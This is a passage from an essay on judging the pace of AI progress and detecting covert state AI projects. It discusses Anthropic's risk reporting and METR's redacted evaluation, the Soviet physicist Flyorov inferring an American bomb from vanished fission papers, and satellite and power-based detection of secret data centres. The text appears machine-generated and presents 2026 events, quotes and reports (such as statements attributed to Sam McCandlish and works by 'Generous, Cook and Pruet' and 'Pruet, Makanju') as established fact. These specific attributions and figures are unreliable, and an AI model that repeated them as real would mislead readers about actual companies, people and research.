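That is a good reason to discount the announcements, but it doesn't fit the events of August well. METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A company trying mainly to impress investors would have published the higher private estimate. Anthropic also had a reason to report a figure below its own danger threshold, since crossing it would invite questions about whether the company should continue. Because Anthropic has incentives both to overstate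 and to understate, an analyst can't correct for them by lowering every figure.

The prospectus is somewhat better evidence than a blog post because investors can sue over false statements in it, which discourages exaggeration. But fear of lawsuits also leads companies to list even remote risks, so an early announcement that the threshold has been met might be a precautionary risk disclosure.

Outside measurement is the more useful protection. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. It could reach its own conclusions, but Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published version and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement defending the removals by Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic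 co-founder responsible for its safety policy. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster.

His argument is reasonable, and it leaves the public in much the same position as the allies whom Washington warned about Ukraine, who could see some of the evidence and had to take the rest on trust. Public data alone would not settle the matter because, according to thezvi, the released models also fit a single jump in ability followed by growth at the old rate, and the acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

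Companies can make the pace easier to check without publishing their methods. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk staff. If two of those organizations measured the pace separately and agreed, the result would depend less on one company's choice of data. OpenAI has published how much its pretrained models' perplexity has fallen over time and has asked others to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A common measure would help only if everyone tested on the same hidden text, since some texts are much easier to predict than others.

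### The missing fission papers

States have more reason than companies to conceal a breakthrough, but others can notice the secrecy itself. In 1940 two young Soviet physicists, Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium atoms occasionally split without anything striking them. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh, went to the university library to see how foreign scientists had responded.

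He found no response. He also found that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the American and British journals, along with the names of the physicists who used to write them. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet bomb project.

Flyorov's inference was good because he had a baseline. Physicists had published nearly 100 papers on fission in the year after its discovery, so silence was a sharp departure. He also knew the field well enough to notice that particular people were missing, while an ordinary reader would have seen journals still full of physics.

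But Flyorov could infer less about American intentions from the silence than he thought. Physicists in the United States had begun withholding their papers by 1940, more than a year before President Roosevelt approved a full effort to build the bomb, because they feared that German scientists would use the results. Many had also stopped publishing because they were working on radar. Flyorov was right about the bomb, but he would have found much the same gap in the journals if the Americans had been worried about German research and had not yet decided to build one.

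Soviet spies in Britain had been reporting to Moscow on the British bomb project since the autumn of 1941, so the letter was at most one reason for the small Soviet programme that began later in 1942.

The same method would work less well on AI companies, because they already keep many techniques secret for commercial reasons. It suits university departments and government laboratories, where researchers normally publish. An analyst could list the researchers in a narrow field and note who stops publishing, leaves without naming a new employer and stops attending conferences. A single researcher who does all three has probably joined a company. If 30 do so within a few months, and all work on the same problem, someone has probably recruited them to work on it.

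Anthropic's redactions had a little of the same effect as the missing papers. The company explained that the details could help others go faster, which told its rivals there was something specific worth finding.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that an absence of announced breakthroughs should not reassure anyone, since other countries would keep any strategic advantage secret. This is nearly right, although silence from a state that would hide a breakthrough is still very weak evidence that it has made none. The same applies to an absence of visible blood stocks when a state would hide them.

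### Finding a covert AI project

A hidden project needs chips, electricity, buildings and people. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) estimated in February that the United States had more than five million graphics processors, the usual chips for AI, dedicated to that work. If each draws about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, a secret site with 100,000 of them would need 140 megawatts, enough to power more than 100,000 American homes. Such a site needs large power lines and gives off a lot of heat, so satellites have a good chance of finding it.

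Recognizing a secret military data centre is harder, because commercial data centres look the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has 200 large data centres and one belongs to a secret military project. Analysts have a test that flags the secret site nine times in ten but also flags one in ten ordinary sites. They will flag about 20 ordinary sites, so a given flagged site has only about a 4 per cent chance of being the secret one. They need further evidence, such as military guards, missing researchers or a data centre with no customers.

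A state with a large AI industry may not need a separate site for secret work. One hundred thousand processors would be no more than 2 per cent of the American total, and moving that many existing chips to secret work would not change the country's power demand. Heavy demand for chips and electricity is therefore a sign that a state could run a large project, much as a large army is a sign that it could invade. It is better evidence that the state is running one if the state buys far more than its companies' needs can explain, or takes computing power from them.

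Nobody knows how large a dangerous project would have to be. Pruet and colleagues list the amount of computing needed to reach key AI thresholds among the main uncertainties. Some work might need so little that satellites would not detect it. Generous and colleagues estimate that AI could generate and test a thousand new methods for breaking a certain kind of code in minutes, for a few hundred dollars.

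In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control is difficult for AI because civilian and military systems often do the same things on the same equipment, whereas nuclear work uses distinctive facilities with few other purposes. Inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets to tell the AI systems apart. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies agree to make military systems distinguishable, for example through separate hardware or verifiable watermarks.

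Such an agreement would give analysts a new indicator, since running a military system on civilian hardware would be a violation. A state that meant to cheat would have reason to leave its systems unmarked, but it would still have to hide them from inspectors and from every engineer who knew the hardware's intended use.

A false alarm could also be dangerous. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. A government that mistook a commercial data centre for a secret weapons project might sabotage it. By the earlier comparison of cost with loss, one flagged building justifies sending someone to look for the missing researchers, but comes nowhere near justifying an attack.
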